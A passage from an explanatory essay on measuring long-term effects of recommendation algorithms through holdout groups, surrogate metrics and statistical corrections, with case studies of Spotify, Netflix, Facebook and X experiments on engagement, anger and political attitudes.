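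The narrowing looks like a by-product of personalization, since recommendations that reflect one person's tastes are more alike. Spotify calculated all the recommendations before the experiment and did not update them, so the system could not learn during the test that narrower listeners were more profitable, or adjust its recommendations to narrow their listening. The effects shrank quickly once the test ended, although Spotify gave everyone a personalized shelf a few weeks later, which would also have reduced the difference. Spotify had a separate long-term holdout at the time, but the study excluded its members, so the results do not show what years of personalization would do.

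The short-video platform that had celebrities tell people to go to sleep used a system that kept learning. Luo and colleagues report that the campaign gave each treated user at most one boosted video. Only 18.5% of the treated group saw a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. Even so, total use rose by 2.18% during the campaign, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

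After the campaign, the recommender showed more videos from categories that celebrity fans already tended to watch. This fits Luo and colleagues' view that the recommender had learned of an unmet demand for celebrity content, and it is hard to explain if the reminders only made people briefly curious. Use of live streams, which the campaign did not affect, stayed the same, as did total use among people who never opened the app at night.

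Here the system's specified objective counteracted a campaign with the opposite aim. The platform ranks videos by predicted viewing and other actions, and late-night viewing counts towards that score like any other viewing. Any lost sleep would be a by-product, since a viewer's tiredness does not itself raise the score. Telling people to go to bed could not prevent the harm alone, because the company still rewarded the system for keeping them awake. A holdout that ended with the campaign would have missed the weeks in which the retrained system kept late-night use high.

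### How often effects reverse

Most of the experts Sigerson and colleagues brought together in 2026 considered reversals rare. Besides changes to content quality or relevance, the main exceptions they named were pricing and games that squeeze money out of players until they leave. Microsoft researchers had looked for an experiment whose result was significant in one direction and later became significant in the other, but found none.

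The most systematic public evidence comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from the first 14 days of each test with the results after 63 days. The tests included 1,098 versions of the personalization system. The conclusions matched about 95% of the time, and the early data never led to the launch of a version that turned out to significantly harm the metric.

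The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that called every version ineffective would have been right about 79% of the time. That is the share of versions that had no significant effect after 63 days. (These rounded figures can't all be exact, since the early method called 86.5% of versions ineffective, which implies at least 7.5% disagreement rather than 5%.) Of the versions favored for launch based on early data, 79% also had a significant benefit at 63 days, but these made up only 65% of all versions with a significant benefit at 63 days.

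The method uses a surrogate, a short-term measure that predicts a long-term outcome. Zhang and colleagues predicted each user's average daily activity over 63 days, μᵢ, from activity on each of the first 14 days:

μᵢ = β₀ + β₁Yᵢ₁ + … + β₁₄Yᵢ,₁₄

They then compared the average prediction in the treatment and control groups. This comparison is valid only if everything the change does to long-term activity shows up in those first 14 days. Clickbait that raises early activity but slowly drives people away would break this assumption.

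A surrogate can also stop working once people start to optimize it. One participant in the 2026 workshop gave the example of a company that finds a link between engagement after 7 days and after 60 days, and then sends everyone a notification every 7 days. Engagement after 7 days goes up, but it no longer predicts engagement after 60 days in the same way. The system has become good at producing seventh-day visits, which the company wanted only as a sign of later engagement.

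Choosing a surrogate is therefore part of specifying the objective. Netflix built a new surrogate using 123 past tests and had calculated it for 257 tests by the time of *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025). A change like this could help detect unintended objectives. If launch decisions had been favoring a side effect because it raised the old surrogate, that side effect should accumulate more slowly under a new surrogate that it raises less.

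Zhang and colleagues argue that short tests are still better for the company. Making up for the missed launches would take about 53% more experiments, and a company can run many more than that if tests last two weeks instead of two months. This is reasonable for finding improvements, but it means that companies mostly select changes by effects that appear within two weeks. The agreement at 63 days is also weak evidence about slower effects. Of the Facebook and YouTube cases above, only YouTube's had reversed by three months, and the loss from removing Facebook's quality terms was reported after two years.

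### What companies choose to reveal

Workshop participants thought published accounts exaggerate how common reversals are, because a reversal makes a better story than a result that stays the same. That is plausible, and the published reversals also tend to flatter the companies. In the official accounts from Facebook and YouTube, sending fewer notifications and demoting trashy videos turned out to be good for business.

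Other kinds of selection would make reversals look rarer than they are. Teams usually stop a test early if the effect is very large in either direction, and they reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. Companies therefore have more evidence about how promising changes turn out than about how bad ones do. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, and their finding that reversals are rare mostly reflects the experience of people in the industry.

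Even if only 1% of tests reversed, a platform that runs 10,000 a year would have 100 reversals a year, and the handful of public cases would be a tiny fraction of them. The reversals would also be concentrated in changes to content quality, which are the changes most likely to affect what people read and believe.

A greater problem is that most disclosed long-term results concern activity or revenue. A feed that made people angrier and more active for ten years would never show a reversal on those metrics. Facebook did compare well-being with a holdout, but we know this from the leak. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, also lists documents about the minimal integrity holdout and a "maximum integrity holdout". Meta now says publicly that it exempts a small sample of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement to measure its safety work. Because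 this holdout consists of posts rather than people, it cannot show what years of exposure do to a user.

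## Keeping a holdout valid for years

To measure how years of exposure affect people, a company has to keep two groups comparable throughout, but random assignment guarantees this only on the first day. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) warn in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* that problems such as unstable identifiers and selective dropout can affect a long experiment's result more than the treatment does.

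### People who leave

Suppose everyone would score 40 for anger without the feed. The feed raises one user in ten to 80 and leaves the rest unchanged, so its average effect is 4 points. If the angrier users then quit because of their anger, the remaining feed users average 40, and a comparison of active users shows no effect because of survivorship bias.

Dropout can bias the comparison even when both groups lose the same number of people. *The Online Laboratory* (2010), a guide to running experiments over the internet, points out that different kinds of people may leave each group. For example, people may leave a holdout with a chronological feed because they are bored, and leave the other group because they are angry. A simple first check is to run a regression to see whether an account's assigned group predicts how many days it was active. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits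 of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) did this for 826 automated accounts and found no sign that assignment affected how long they lasted. With real people, researchers should also compare what those who left each group were like before the experiment.

The usual remedy for users dropping out is intention-to-treat analysis, which counts all users in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they stayed. *Early Detection of Long Term Evaluation Criteria in Online Controlled Experiments* (2019) describes a test at the advertising company Perion, which showed display ads on a search home page to about 98,000 users and withheld them from 99,000. After 14 days, revenue per user was 2.2% higher with the ads. After 90 days it was 2.0% lower, because dissatisfied users had left. Dividing revenue by only the users who remained would have hidden some of that loss.

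This method works well for revenue because people who leave bring in nothing, so the company can record zero for them. To measure their anger, it has to reach them outside the app. Suppose that 10% of each group has left and can't be reached, and that the rest average 42 on a 0 to 100 anger scale with the feed and 40 without it. The missing people could have any score on that scale, so the feed group's true mean lies between 37.8 and 47.8 and the holdout's between 36 and 46. Without further assumptions, the effect could be anywhere from −8.2 to +11.8 points. Paying leavers to answer a survey may improve the experiment more than adding millions of active users.

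Intention-to-treat analysis also deals with members who change their settings, but it then measures the effect of being assigned the feed, not of using it. If 90% of the treated group and 20% of the holdout end up using the feed, and the groups differ by 1.4 points, the estimated effect of use is

1.4 / (0.9 − 0.2) = 2 points

This applies to people whose assignment determined whether they used the feed. It assumes that assignment affects anger only through use and that nobody does the opposite of what they were assigned.

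### Lost identifiers and second accounts

A company randomizes accounts, devices or cookies (small files a website uses to recognize a browser) rather than people directly. Microsoft advises its experimenters to use cookies only in short tests, because users who clear them can land in the other group on their next visit. Platforms that require a login have the same problem when people open second accounts.

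Coey and Bailey (2016), in *People and Cookies*, work out what such an experiment measures. If a person has n cookies, each treated with probability p, and μ(e) is the average outcome when e of them are treated, the difference between treated and control cookies approaches

E[μ(X + 1) − μ(X)], where X follows a binomial distribution with n − 1 trials and probability p

A test that randomizes by cookie estimates the effect of treating one more of a person's cookies, given how many of their other cookies are already treated. If a person has n cookies and each adds the same amount, this estimate is too small by a factor of n. Using Facebook data on advertising, Coey and Bailey found that cookie-level tests underestimated the effect on a person by a factor of about three. The tests also required two to three times as many people for the same statistical power.

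When people have more than one account, a small holdout can underestimate a feed's effect more than a large one. For example, anger among people with two accounts might average 40 if neither account has the feed, 41.8 if one does and 42 if both do. In a 1% holdout, the other account of a held-out user nearly always has the feed, so the experiment mostly compares 42 with 41.8 and estimates an effect of about 0.2 points when the true effect is 2. A platform can reduce this error by linking accounts that belong to the same person before assigning them to groups.

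### New users and a system that keeps changing

A holdout chosen once contains nobody who joined later, and its members become less typical of the platform over the years. A short enrollment window also skews the sample, because enrolling whoever opens the app in a certain week includes too many heavy users and misses people who were away. Sigerson and colleagues call this "activity bias."

*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) shows how a changing population can lead an early test among existing users to favor an algorithm that eventually shrinks the platform. In Ma's model, new users arrive in every period, and existing ones leave at rates that depend on the quality of their recommendations and on traits the system can't observe. Ma simulated a new algorithm that improved quality by 75% for one segment of users and reduced it by 6.25%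 for another. The total number of users rose for two periods and stayed above its old level until the seventh, but it eventually settled about 3.5% below that level. The segment with better recommendations grew quickly and then stopped growing, while the other segment, which had more users to begin with, shrank more slowly.

Re-sampling keeps the population current. Each month, the company can place a random 1% of new accounts in the holdout and compare them with the other accounts created that month. The new holdout members have never had the feed, so the never-exposed holdout can continue indefinitely.

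The treatment changes as well. Sigerson and colleagues suggest writing a user's outcome at time t as a function of every version up to that point:

Yᵢ,ₜ(Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₜ)

A three-year estimate compares two sequences of feed versions, so it doesn't measure the effect of any single version. Even if engineers change nothing, the treatment changes as the algorithm keeps training on new data.

With staggered cohorts, the company can break the total down by period. At the start of each year, it freezes a new random group on the version then in use. The invented results below are from the end of the third year, when users on the current version average 42.

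| Group | Mean anger | Difference from current users | Added effect of that year's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at the start of year 1 | 40.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Frozen at the start of year 2 | 41.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Frozen at the start of year 3 | 41.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The last column comes from comparing each cohort with the next one, so every comparison is still between random groups observed at the same time. A company could use the breakdown to see whether anger rose most in years when it judged versions by clicks. But the changes made in year 1 might have had a different effect when combined with later ones. Kufluk (2022), a former Twitter engineer, recalls that two changes that each raised a metric by 10% alone sometimes raised it by only 10% together.

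Slow effects on users are hard to separate from the effect of what the feed shows that day, which varies with the season and with other updates. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) reports that at Google these variations could overshadow the slow effects, and that the team found it basically impossible to correct for them with a statistical model. Instead, after months of different treatment, Google gave both groups the same version and attributed any remaining difference to their past exposure. This method can measure effects that outlast the treatment, but only after the treatment ends.

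To get results sooner, Google also drew a new random group from the control pool every day and gave it the treatment for that day only. This group sees the same thing that day as people who have had the treatment for months, so comparing the two shows the effect of past exposure. Suppose long-term users of the feed average 42, holdout members who get it for one day average 40.3, and the rest of the holdout averages 40. Then 0.3 points come from that day's posts and 1.7 from past exposure. Studies of this kind contributed to Google's decision to cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years.

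### How large an effect has to be

Two million people seems an enormous control group, but a rare outcome may affect only a handful of them. Let p be the share of the holdout that experiences some outcome, and N_c and N_t the sizes of the holdout and the treated group. For a test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the smallest detectable relative change is approximately

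2.8 × √[(1/N_c + 1/N_t) / p]

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the false alarm rate, and 0.84, for the chance of detection. With 2 million people held out and 8 million treated, the formula gives these results:

| How common the outcome is without the feed | Expected cases in the holdout | Increase needed for detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20,000 | 2.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 221%, or more than triple |

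If the outcome were a psychiatric emergency that affects 1 in 10,000 users, the feed could increase cases by 15%, or 120 additional cases among the 8 million, and most experiments would still not show a significant difference.

The last row is too optimistic because the formula assumes the estimate is normally distributed. With only two expected cases in the holdout, an exact test would need roughly a fivefold increase. *t-Testing the Waters* (2025) checked the normal approximation on data from a consumer app and found that it failed for some kinds of user activity even with about a million users per group. It tended to fail for highly skewed outcomes, where most people score near zero and a few score very high.

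Averages also dilute effects on small groups. Suppose that the feed raises anger by half a standard deviation in 0.1% of users and does nothing to anyone else. The average effect is 0.0005 standard deviations, so the number of people required in each group is

2 × 2.8² / (0.001 × 0.5)² ≈ 63 million

If researchers knew in advance who was vulnerable, they would need only about 63 vulnerable people per group, and a random group of 63,000 would contain that many. A good guess about who is at risk can therefore help far more than a larger holdout. They should define the subgroup by characteristics recorded before assignment, since the feed can alter anything they record later.

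If researchers have no good guess about which subgroup is affected, they can search for it. *Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Quantile Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2018) presents an algorithm that scans combinations of characteristics for the subgroup whose whole distribution of outcomes changed most. It outperformed competing methods when the effect was weak or the affected group was small. A search through many subgroups will find some that differ only by chance, so the researchers need a way to limit false alarms.

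### Looking for an effect nobody named

An effect that nobody specified may go unmeasured. In 1992, the US Congress funded Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that helped families move to new neighborhoods. Congress asked for reports on housing, employment and education, plus "any other information" that officials considered appropriate. *Machine-Learning Tests for Effects on Multiple Outcomes* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Spiess, 2017) recounts that interviews with participants suggested the biggest changes were instead in trauma and anxiety, because people felt safer. Later surveys confirmed that some of the most important effects fell under "other information". A platform could likewise interview a few dozen people from each group before deciding which outcomes to measure across millions of users.

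Measuring more outcomes produces more false alarms. If a company tests 1,000 outcomes at the 5% level and the feed affects none of them, it should expect about 50 to look affected by chance. Researchers can pre-register their outcomes and methods by publishing them before seeing the data. This stops them from presenting a chance result as the one they were looking for, but they can't pre-register an outcome that nobody has thought of.

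The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 1,000 outcomes would need a p-value below 0.00005. This limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, but the company would need about three times as many people to detect an effect of the same size. A less strict alternative is to control the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. In the standard procedure, researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest k for which

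p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × q

where m is the number of tests and q is the share of false alarms they will accept. They then report the k outcomes with the smallest p-values. With 1,000 outcomes and q at 10%, they could report 20 findings if the 20th smallest p-value were at most 0.002, and should expect no more than about two to be false. This is a sensible standard for drawing up a list of suspected side effects to investigate. It is too loose for accusing a company of causing any particular one.

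Researchers can also use half of the people to find candidates and the other half to test them. If the first half produces 60 candidates, the second test has to correct for only those 60, so each needs a p-value below about 0.0008. Each stage has half as many people, which raises the standard error by about 41%. *Identifying Sparse Treatment Effects in High-dimensional Outcome Spaces* (Jeong, Fox and Johari, 2024) proposes a more automated version for cases where a treatment affects only a few of many outcomes. A statistical method called the Lasso selects the outcomes that seem to have changed, and researchers then test only those. In simulations, this detected more effects than combining all the outcomes into fixed summaries.

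If the data are split in half, with one half used to find an effect and the other to confirm it, the two halves must contain different people. If the holdout happened to include slightly calmer people from the start, it will probably still be calmer next year, so a second year of data from the same groups can repeat a false alarm. Data from before the experiment can reveal some of these chance differences, but a newly drawn holdout gives a better test.

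### Training a classifier to tell the groups apart

Researchers can test all the outcomes together by checking whether they reveal who had the feed. Ludwig and colleagues train a machine-learning model on part of the data to guess each person's group from their outcomes, then measure its errors on the remaining people. To check whether luck could explain its accuracy, they shuffle those people's group labels many times and recalculate the errors. If the model does better with the real labels than with 99% of the shuffled ones, the p-value is about 0.01. The test's false alarm rate is correct for any sample size and any type of model.

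A classifier can use changes in how outcomes relate to one another, which a comparison of averages ignores. Ludwig and colleagues describe a treatment that stops high blood pressure from causing heart attacks without lowering blood pressure. Heart attacks become less common on average, but the clearest sign of the treatment's effect is that people with high blood pressure no longer have more of them than others. Similarly, a feed might strengthen the link between anger and clicks while changing neither average much. This would matter because tuning for clicks can favor anger only if angry people click more.

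Athey, Nareklishvili and Spiess (2026), in *Debiased Conditional Independence Tests for Causal Effects*, extend the approach to experiments in which the chance of treatment varies between people. If a company holds out more users in some countries than in others, a classifier could guess the group from a user's language. Their tests therefore ask whether outcomes improve the guess beyond what background characteristics already allow:

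P(D = 1 | Y, X) = P(D = 1 | X)

Here D is 1 for people with the feed, Y is each person's outcomes and X is their background characteristics. The equation holds if the feed has no effect on the distribution of outcomes among people with the same background. In simulations, the tests had much more power than a standard joint test of averages, often more than twice as much, when effects varied between people or followed unusual distributions. They also performed well when an intervention helped some people and harmed others, which can leave the average effect near zero.

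Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, used a classifier to investigate Google's ads. Their tool, AdFisher, ran automated browsers with different histories or settings and trained a model to tell the groups apart by the ads they received. AdFisher was not set up to look for job ads, but it detected that browsers set to "male" more often saw ads from a career coaching agency that promised large salaries. The researchers could not determine whether Google, the advertisers or some interaction between them was responsible.

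A classifier that can tell the groups apart proves only that they differ in some way. Athey and colleagues say that their tests are not designed to estimate an effect's direction or size, and Ludwig and colleagues describe interpreting the signal as an open challenge. On a platform, the difference may also be trivial. Given raw activity logs, a model could identify users of the ranked feed from the order in which they read posts, so researchers should give it only outcomes that matter in themselves, such as sleep, mood or spending. Even a meaningful difference could be a by-product rather than an objective, but researchers can investigate that specific effect with the blocking and retuning experiments described earlier.

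### When teams tune against the holdout

Every time a company uses a holdout to choose between versions, the holdout becomes less reliable for measuring the winner's effect. If a team tests 20 versions that have no effect on daily use, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.1%, the best version will appear to raise daily use by about 0.19% on average.

This is the "winner's curse". *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the exaggeration is greater when the estimates are noisier, the selection threshold is stricter, or the true effect is smaller. It also makes ordinary confidence intervals invalid. Running more experiments may not help, since *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* finds that the bias can persist even with an infinite number of them. Measuring the winner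 again in people whose data were not used to choose it removes the bias.

Recruiting new people for the holdout would not correct the bias that arises when a company uses its measurements to choose between versions of its feed. Suppose a company surveys the holdout about anger every quarter and rejects any version that makes feed users report more of it. A version that leaves people resentful will pass if they wouldn't call the feeling anger. After many rounds, the company has selected for versions whose side effects do not appear in its survey. A reassuring result is then only weak evidence that the feed is harmless, though it would have been informative if nobody had used the survey to make decisions.

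A company that wants an independent check therefore needs a second holdout that no team uses to set goals or choose versions. It also needs some outcomes that the product teams have not seen. It can look at this holdout only occasionally. If it finds a problem and keeps adjusting the feed until the problem disappears from the data, it will need another group to find out whether the problem is gone.

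### The costs of withholding

Holdouts cost money because their members use an older or simpler product. Suppose a platform earns $40 a year from each user and its current ranking increases use by 4%, the share of use Netflix estimated it would lose by returning to its algorithm of ten years ago. If revenue is proportional to use, holding out 2 million people costs $3.2 million a year. Engineers also have to keep the old version working, which is one reason platforms tend to reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. At Twitter, according to Kufluk, teams typically kept 5% of users on a new feature and 5% off it, and ended the comparison after a quarter or two.

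*SQR* recommends long holdouts mainly when users are likely to respond differently over time, for instance because they need time to discover a feature. It also recommends them when an early gain is so large that the company will include it in its financial forecasts. Neither reason applies to a search for unintended objectives. Such a search may produce nothing of commercial value, so a company deciding on business grounds would probably end the holdout too soon.

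The ethics of a holdout depend on what the company withholds. If the company suspects that a feed harms people, the holdout may be the safer group, and keeping people off the feed needs little justification. Withholding a protection, as TikTok did with its control group, is much harder to defend.

Withholding a protection from the holdout is a bigger problem when the harm is rare, because the company needs a large holdout to detect the benefit. Suppose that a protection reduces some serious harm to 1 case per 10,000 users, and that a company withholds it from 2 million people while 8 million have it. The holdout would have 200 cases if the protection did nothing. The company would have a good chance of detecting a benefit only if the holdout had more than 40 additional cases, all of which the protection would have prevented. A smaller holdout would expose fewer people but could detect only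 a larger benefit.

A company can avoid most of this by giving safety changes to everyone, including the holdout. It then can't measure the long-term effects of those changes, but it can still compare early and late recipients during a gradual rollout, which delays the protection by weeks instead of years. Rotating the holdout's members would spread the burden of missing ordinary improvements more fairly. But following each person for only six months can't show what the feed does to people over three years, so a study of slow effects has to keep at least some of the same people in the holdout the whole time.

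## Field experiments run from outside the platform

Academics can rarely use a company's holdout, so they recruit volunteers and create their own control groups, usually for a few weeks or months. These experiments are much smaller and shorter than Twitter's, but the researchers often survey participants about their political opinions.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

During the 2020 US election, Meta and a team of academics tested several changes to Facebook and Instagram on users who had agreed to take part. In the best-known experiment, a randomly chosen group saw posts in reverse chronological order from September 24 to December 23, while the control group kept the normal ranking. This was a withdrawal experiment, since the participants were already used to ranked feeds. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarizes the results.

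The chronological group spent about half as much time on the platforms as the control group, according to the newspaper Dawn. On Facebook, the chronological group saw a share of content from untrustworthy sources that was more than two-thirds higher, and almost 50% less uncivil content. The researchers detected no difference in polarization, knowledge of the news or turnout.

Other experiments in the project had similar results. Removing reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds cut the share of untrustworthy news from 6.2% to 2.5% without detectably changing polarization. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023) describes an experiment with 23,377 users that reduced content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The reduction had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes.

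Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, said in UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms in 2020 Election* (2023) that they did not know why attitudes hadn't changed. They suggested that the experiment may have been too short, or that people may get their information from many other places. They also noted that the platforms had been around for a long time. Three months without ranking might not undo the effects of years with it.

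A null result for one person's feed is also compatible with a large effect of social media as a whole. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked for Facebook and Twitter, puts the effects in three of the experiments at less than 0.03 standard deviations. Affective polarization (dislike of the other party compared with one's own) grew by 1.1 standard deviations in the US over 40 years. Cunningham guesses that the aggregate effect is 10 or 20 times what these experiments would measure, partly because the experiments didn't change the feeds of participants' friends and families. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations would then become 0.3–0.6, or roughly a quarter to a half of the 40-year increase.

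He adds that the results are consistent with social media having caused the entire increase, but that would require a multiplier of about 37. He doubts that it caused even half, because polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed and other countries have not had a similar rise.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

The control group's feed changed during the experiment. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used a separate Meta dataset to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by around 24% after November 3. The original study had found a 40.9% lower share of untrustworthy content in ranked feeds than in chronological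 ones, so the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of that gap.

A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose that the changes reduced the ranked feed's share by 24% from November 3 onwards, which was 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and did not affect the chronological feed. On average, the ranked feed's share would then have been

(40 + 51 × 0.76) / 91 ≈ 0.87

of its usual level. With the usual ranking, it would have been 0.591 / 0.87 ≈ 0.68 of the chronological feed's share, so the gap would have been about 32% instead of 41%. Ranking would still have reduced exposure, but by less. The two datasets define "untrustworthy" differently, and a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the drop, so the true correction could be larger.

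Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that the original study's researchers replied that their results concerned the ranking Facebook used at the time and that their paper had warned readers about this. They stood by their overall conclusions. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

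The reply is reasonable, but it makes the study's result much narrower, because the ranked feed in the comparison was partly an emergency version that Meta dropped a few months later. The dispute is mainly about what people saw, and nobody has established that the usual ranking would have changed their attitudes.

Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company could improve its algorithm while researchers are studying it and change it back afterwards. They do not accuse Meta of doing so. But academics had to register their plans in advance, and Meta did not have to register changes to its ranking. The public still doesn't know the exact timing or effects of most of the 63 changes. An auditor looking for unintended objectives would need that information, because good results over three months may be due to temporary rules.

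### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports one such experiment on active US users recruited through the polling firm YouGov. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

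Before the study, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The lottery assigned some people in each group to switch feeds and the rest to stay, which created two experiments, one with 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed and one with 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed.

| Outcome | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
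| Sharing Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Calling investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Index of all policy and news attitudes | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD |

The first three rows are in percentage points and the others in standard deviations (SD). Positive numbers in the attitude index mean more conservative views. A shift of 0.12 SD would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile. The change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. The effects of switching on are all statistically significant except those on polarization and partisanship, and none of the effects of switching off is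 significant.

A significant result next to an insignificant one does not prove that the two differ, but here the difference is fairly clear. The published p-value for switching off implies a standard error of about 0.023, so the 95% confidence interval for the index runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.06. A full reversal would be −0.12, far outside that range. If switching on and switching off had equal and opposite effects, the two estimates should add up to zero. Their sum is 0.14, with a standard error of

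√(0.043² + 0.023²) ≈ 0.05

which puts it almost three standard errors from zero.

### Why switching off did not reverse the effect

To find out what the algorithm promoted, Gauthier and colleagues had several hundred participants install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Political activists wrote 27.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 21.5% in the chronological one. News outlets had a smaller share of the algorithmic feed, at 11.3% compared with 26.7%. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one.

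People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of activists, so by the end even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change whom they followed. They kept receiving posts from accounts they may have found through the algorithm months or years earlier.

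A simple model explains the asymmetry. Let r be the effect of what the algorithm shows someone today, and f the effect of the accounts they have followed because of the algorithm.

Has never had the algorithm: 0
Has the algorithm: f + r
Had the algorithm, then lost it: f

The measured effect is f + r for switching on and −r for switching off. If f is 0.10 and r is 0.02, the effect is 0.12 in the first experiment and −0.02, close to zero, in the second.

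The model also fits earlier studies in which people quit a platform and so also stopped seeing posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues point out that quitting Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In another part of the 2020 project, quitting before the election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, although that result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

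The main weakness of this explanation is that participants had chosen their starting feeds themselves, so the contrast between the two experiments is not fully randomized, although each is a fair comparison on its own. Those who began on the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but people who deliberately avoid an algorithm may also differ in personality and may react to it more strongly.

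The sample consisted of paid panel members who used X at least several times a month, and infrequent users would probably have changed less. About 85% of participants reported keeping to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the extension confirmed this for 89% of those who ran it. If 15% of each group used the wrong feed, the measured effect was diluted, and the effect of actually using the algorithm would be 0.12 / (0.85 − 0.15) ≈ 0.17 standard deviations. The results describe X's algorithm in summer 2023, and X could change it without telling anyone.

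The experiment doesn't show whether a shift to the right was an objective of X's ranking. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, and the share of posts from liberal activists rose by about 25%, close to the 31% rise for conservative activists. This looks like ranking by engagement, with the political tilt as a by-product. It is harder to tell whether the new follows were also a by-product. Following more accounts may give people a reason to come back, so a company that chose versions of the feed by how much people used them could select for one that gets users to follow activists. Even then, the users' change of opinion could be a by-product.

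The asymmetry is a strong argument for using never-exposed holdouts instead of withdrawal experiments, including in studies of chatbots. Even the switch-on experiment probably understates the total effect, since many people on the chronological feed must have used the ranked one after Twitter made it the default. Twitter's permanent control group could have been a better comparison, but the published study measured only which tweets the group's members saw, not their opinions.

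### Changing one ingredient

Turning an algorithm on or off changes many things at once. If ingredient k of the feed changes by Δxₖ and has an effect of bₖ per unit on someone's attitudes, then in a simple additive model the experiment measures only the total:

ΔY = b₁Δx₁ + b₂Δx₂ + …

On Facebook, chronological order reduced uncivil content but increased untrustworthy content, and the effects of these two changes on polarization could have canceled out. To isolate the effect of one kind of content, researchers have to change users' exposure to it while leaving the rest of the feed alone. They can do this with a browser extension that reorders posts before the user sees them.

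*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski et al., 2024) reports two such experiments, run with 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days without changes, a browser extension altered the treated users' feeds for seven days, moving flagged posts far down the feed in one experiment and inserting extra ones in the other.

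Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Reducing exposure to flagged posts by 91% raised these ratings by 2.11 degrees, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Increasing exposure by 23% lowered them by 2.48 degrees, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. The opposite signs make a causal effect more credible, although each result was only just statistically significant. Oddly, the increase had an effect of similar size even though it changed exposure much less. The inserted posts all matched the user's own political side, which may have strengthened their effect, or the true effects may differ from these imprecise estimates.

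In short surveys inside the feed, participants also reported feeling about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer of these posts, and about 5 points angrier when they saw more. The researchers found no significant effect on emotions in a survey after the experiment, so these changes were probably short-lived.

This kind of experiment can also test whether an effect increases the metric a platform optimizes. If hostile posts, or the hostility they cause, increased engagement, the group shown more of these posts should have engaged more. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in visits, time spent, reposts or likes. But the repost rate was 1.07% in that group and 0.52% in its control group, and in the other experiment it fell from 0.74% to 0.46%. These effects would be large if real, but the study was too small to confirm them. A platform could detect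 much smaller effects in its own tests and select for them.

An exploratory analysis suggests that the ranker promotes hostile posts as a by-product of promoting political ones. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but flagged political posts got no more than moderate ones. A ranker tuned for engagement would therefore tend to promote political posts, including hostile ones. An on-off comparison could not have separated politics from hostility, because it changes the amount of both together.

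### Five alternative rankings for six months

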